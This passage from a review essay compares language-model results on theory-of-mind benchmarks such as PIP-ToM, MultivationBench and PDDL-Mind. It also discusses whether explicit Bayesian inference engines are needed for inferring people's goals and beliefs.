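| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0 | 49.7 | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7 | 90.3 | 84.3 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 89.0 | 94.6 |

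On its own, GPT-5.4 answered almost every belief question correctly but did no better than guessing on the goal questions. Its score near 50% on those is an average, so it could have done much better on some types of goal question than on others. That might be the case if it shared GPT-4V's mistake about people who open a container and take nothing.

The setup affects these scores. GPT-4o scored 63.6% on the interactions here but 50.6% in the original study. PIP-ToM has rules written for particular kinds of question, so some of its advantage may come from the researchers' knowledge of the tests.

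In one analysis, the researchers removed the separate records, so the program used everything that had happened when judging what one person thought or wanted. Accuracy on the goal questions fell from 90.3% to 76.0% with GPT-4o. They then examined 121 questions that only the full program had answered correctly. In 62.8% of them, the reduced versions had relied on information that the person didn't have or on the overall state of the scene. An observer who assumes that the friend knows about the chocolate makes the same mistake.

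*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested how models interpret motives as a story unfolds. In one story, Debbie reaches for a phone at a formal dinner. At first, she may just be curious. Later images show family photographs on the screen, and the story makes clear that she feels isolated, so she more likely wants to connect with her family.

The researchers collected 4,023 actions from 1,000 illustrated stories and asked four questions about each. The answer options for two of the questions are standard psychological categories of motives, and those for the other two are motives written for the story. A question can have more than one correct answer. In the hardest set, with options based on 16 basic desires, people chose exactly the right answers 63.9% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash. No model answered every question correctly in more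 than 0.8% of the stories.

Most models chose too many motives more often than they missed correct ones. Chung and colleagues suggest that the models failed to drop earlier interpretations when new evidence arrived. That is plausible, but a model that tends to select too many options, whatever the evidence, would show the same pattern.

The stories add facts about particular people, but they usually also show new behaviour. For example, Debbie first reaches for the phone and then looks at photographs, and the answer options change between the two questions. A supplementary analysis keeps the action the same and varies the context, which is closer to a fair test, although removing part of a story is different from changing one fact about Debbie. None of the eight models is from 2026.

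Other recent tests ask different questions:

- *CoMMET* (2026) uses illustrated stories and several rounds of questions. In one, Leo changes his mind about which toy he wants, and the model has to say which one his mother thinks he wants. The story contains a relevant fact about Leo, but the test doesn't compare it with a version in which he never changes his mind.
- Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Only ToM*, study goals, beliefs and future actions in first-person videos. They deliberately leave out written descriptions, so there is no background fact to change.
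- Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, have one simulated character guide another to a hidden reward or mislead them about it. The 11 vision-language models were small, with at most about 14 billion parameters, and most couldn't produce consistent signals through movement and gaze. The characters behave differently in each trial, so this isn't a test of how a new fact changes the meaning of the same behaviour.

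As of December 2026, no published test appears to have shown a model released that year the same behaviour twice, with one fact about the person changed the second time. Older models' scores can't replace such a test, because GPT-5.4 improved greatly on GPT-4o in some kinds of question and much less in others.

### Is a separate inference engine necessary?

*From Word Models to World Models*, a 2023 paper on translating language into probabilistic programs, argues that explicit programs make reasoning easier to inspect and that they respond to each new piece of information. If the friend's hunger doesn't affect the program's conclusion, a reader can check whether the translation left it out or the prior didn't change.

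General-purpose models can also write out their reasoning, but this is a weaker check than an explicit program provides, because the numbers shown in the program are the ones that produce the answer. De Haan and colleagues note that models don't always include their actual reasoning in what they write.

Programs such as AutoToM, LIMP and PIP-ToM are only partly open to inspection because they get many of their probabilities from a language model. A reader can see that dragging the chair has a probability of 0.1 for someone who wants a snack, but not why the language model produced that number.

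Adding a separate planning model can also make results worse if it lacks something important. BIP-ALM did well on questions about one person looking for objects, but scored 33.9% on questions about interactions between two people, about the same as guessing. It had no way to represent an intention to help or hinder. Most general-purpose models scored above 45% on those questions, though they were still far from perfect.

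The progress of general-purpose models gives some reason to doubt that a separate planning model is necessary. GPT-5.4 alone scored higher than AutoToM with GPT-4o at judging whether one person was helping or hindering another. But GPT-5.4 also improved with PIP-ToM, especially at identifying goals in the household videos, where its score rose from 49.7% to 91.3%. To show that the inference itself caused this gain, researchers would need to give GPT-5.4 the same written record of events and ask it directly.

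The gain may come from tracking the situation rather than from Bayes' rule. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes PDDL-Mind, which turns a story into an initial state and a series of actions, using fixed rules for what each action changes. It tracks the situation explicitly but has no inverse-planning stage. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o scored 85.7% on the household goal questions, compared with 69.3% for AutoToM. This suggests that GPT-4o can often infer a goal once it has an accurate account of where things are and who has seen them.

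The earlier result from Shi and colleagues suggests the opposite, since a correct list of actions barely helped GPT-4o. But with only a list of actions, the model still has to work out what each person knew at each moment. A good test would give the same model the list alone, the list with a record of each person's knowledge, and each of these two inputs with inverse planning added.

Training may provide another alternative, as Qiu and colleagues argue in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also combines explicit programs with training. If this approach works for goal inference, an engine could help train a model that no longer needs one when it answers.

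The most important question about such training is how far it transfers. A model that learns to revise its judgment when told that someone is hungry should also revise correctly when told about a habit, a false belief or a relationship, none of which appeared in training. Otherwise it may have learned only how to handle one kind of fact, not the general method.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) has a useful qualification in its title. Like the people who judged the writers of assigned essays, a model could reason consistently from false beliefs and still reach the wrong answer. An explicit engine given the same numbers would make the same error, but a researcher could find and correct the wrong number.
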